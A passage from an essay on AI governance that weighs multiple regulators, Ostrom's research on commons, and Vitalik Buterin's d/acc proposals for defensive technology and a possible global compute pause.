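If developers can choose their regulator, extra regulators make things worse. If every regulator has a veto, almost no dangerous projects get through, but many useful ones are blocked too, and the companies with the most lawyers will cope best. A majority vote would let through just under 1% of dangerous projects and block just under 1% of useful ones. All these figures would be much worse if the same lobbyists or the same president influenced all five regulators.

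Ostrom's cases also differ from AI in ways that make her findings less reassuring. Her villagers knew each other, could see what their neighbours were doing and could usually recover from one bad season, whereas AI companies can hide a training run and one serious mistake might be irreversible. Her findings are good evidence against the claim that only a central authority can make people cooperate, but they don't show that many separate authorities could control a technology that develops as fast as AI.

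### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes reducing the need for a strong authority. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people hand power to a central protector when attack is easy, and that they would have less reason to do this if they could protect themselves easily. He therefore wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that favour defence, such as better air filters and faster vaccines against engineered diseases, more secure software, and tools that help people check claims online. He calls the idea d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

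This approach follows Jervis's argument that states feel less threatened when defence is easier than attack. It also suits people who trust neither AI companies nor governments, since nobody has to be in charge. But some defences work only if nearly everyone adopts them. Air filters in a few offices, for example, won't stop an epidemic. Inventors also can't always know whom a tool will help, since an AI that finds flaws in software so that its owner can fix them can also find them for an attacker.

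Buterin doubts that defence alone would be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments should first make people liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, they should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

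The approval would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. That would remove the most tempting way to abuse the power, though they could still threaten to stop everyone. The system wouldn't affect chips that companies bought before it began.
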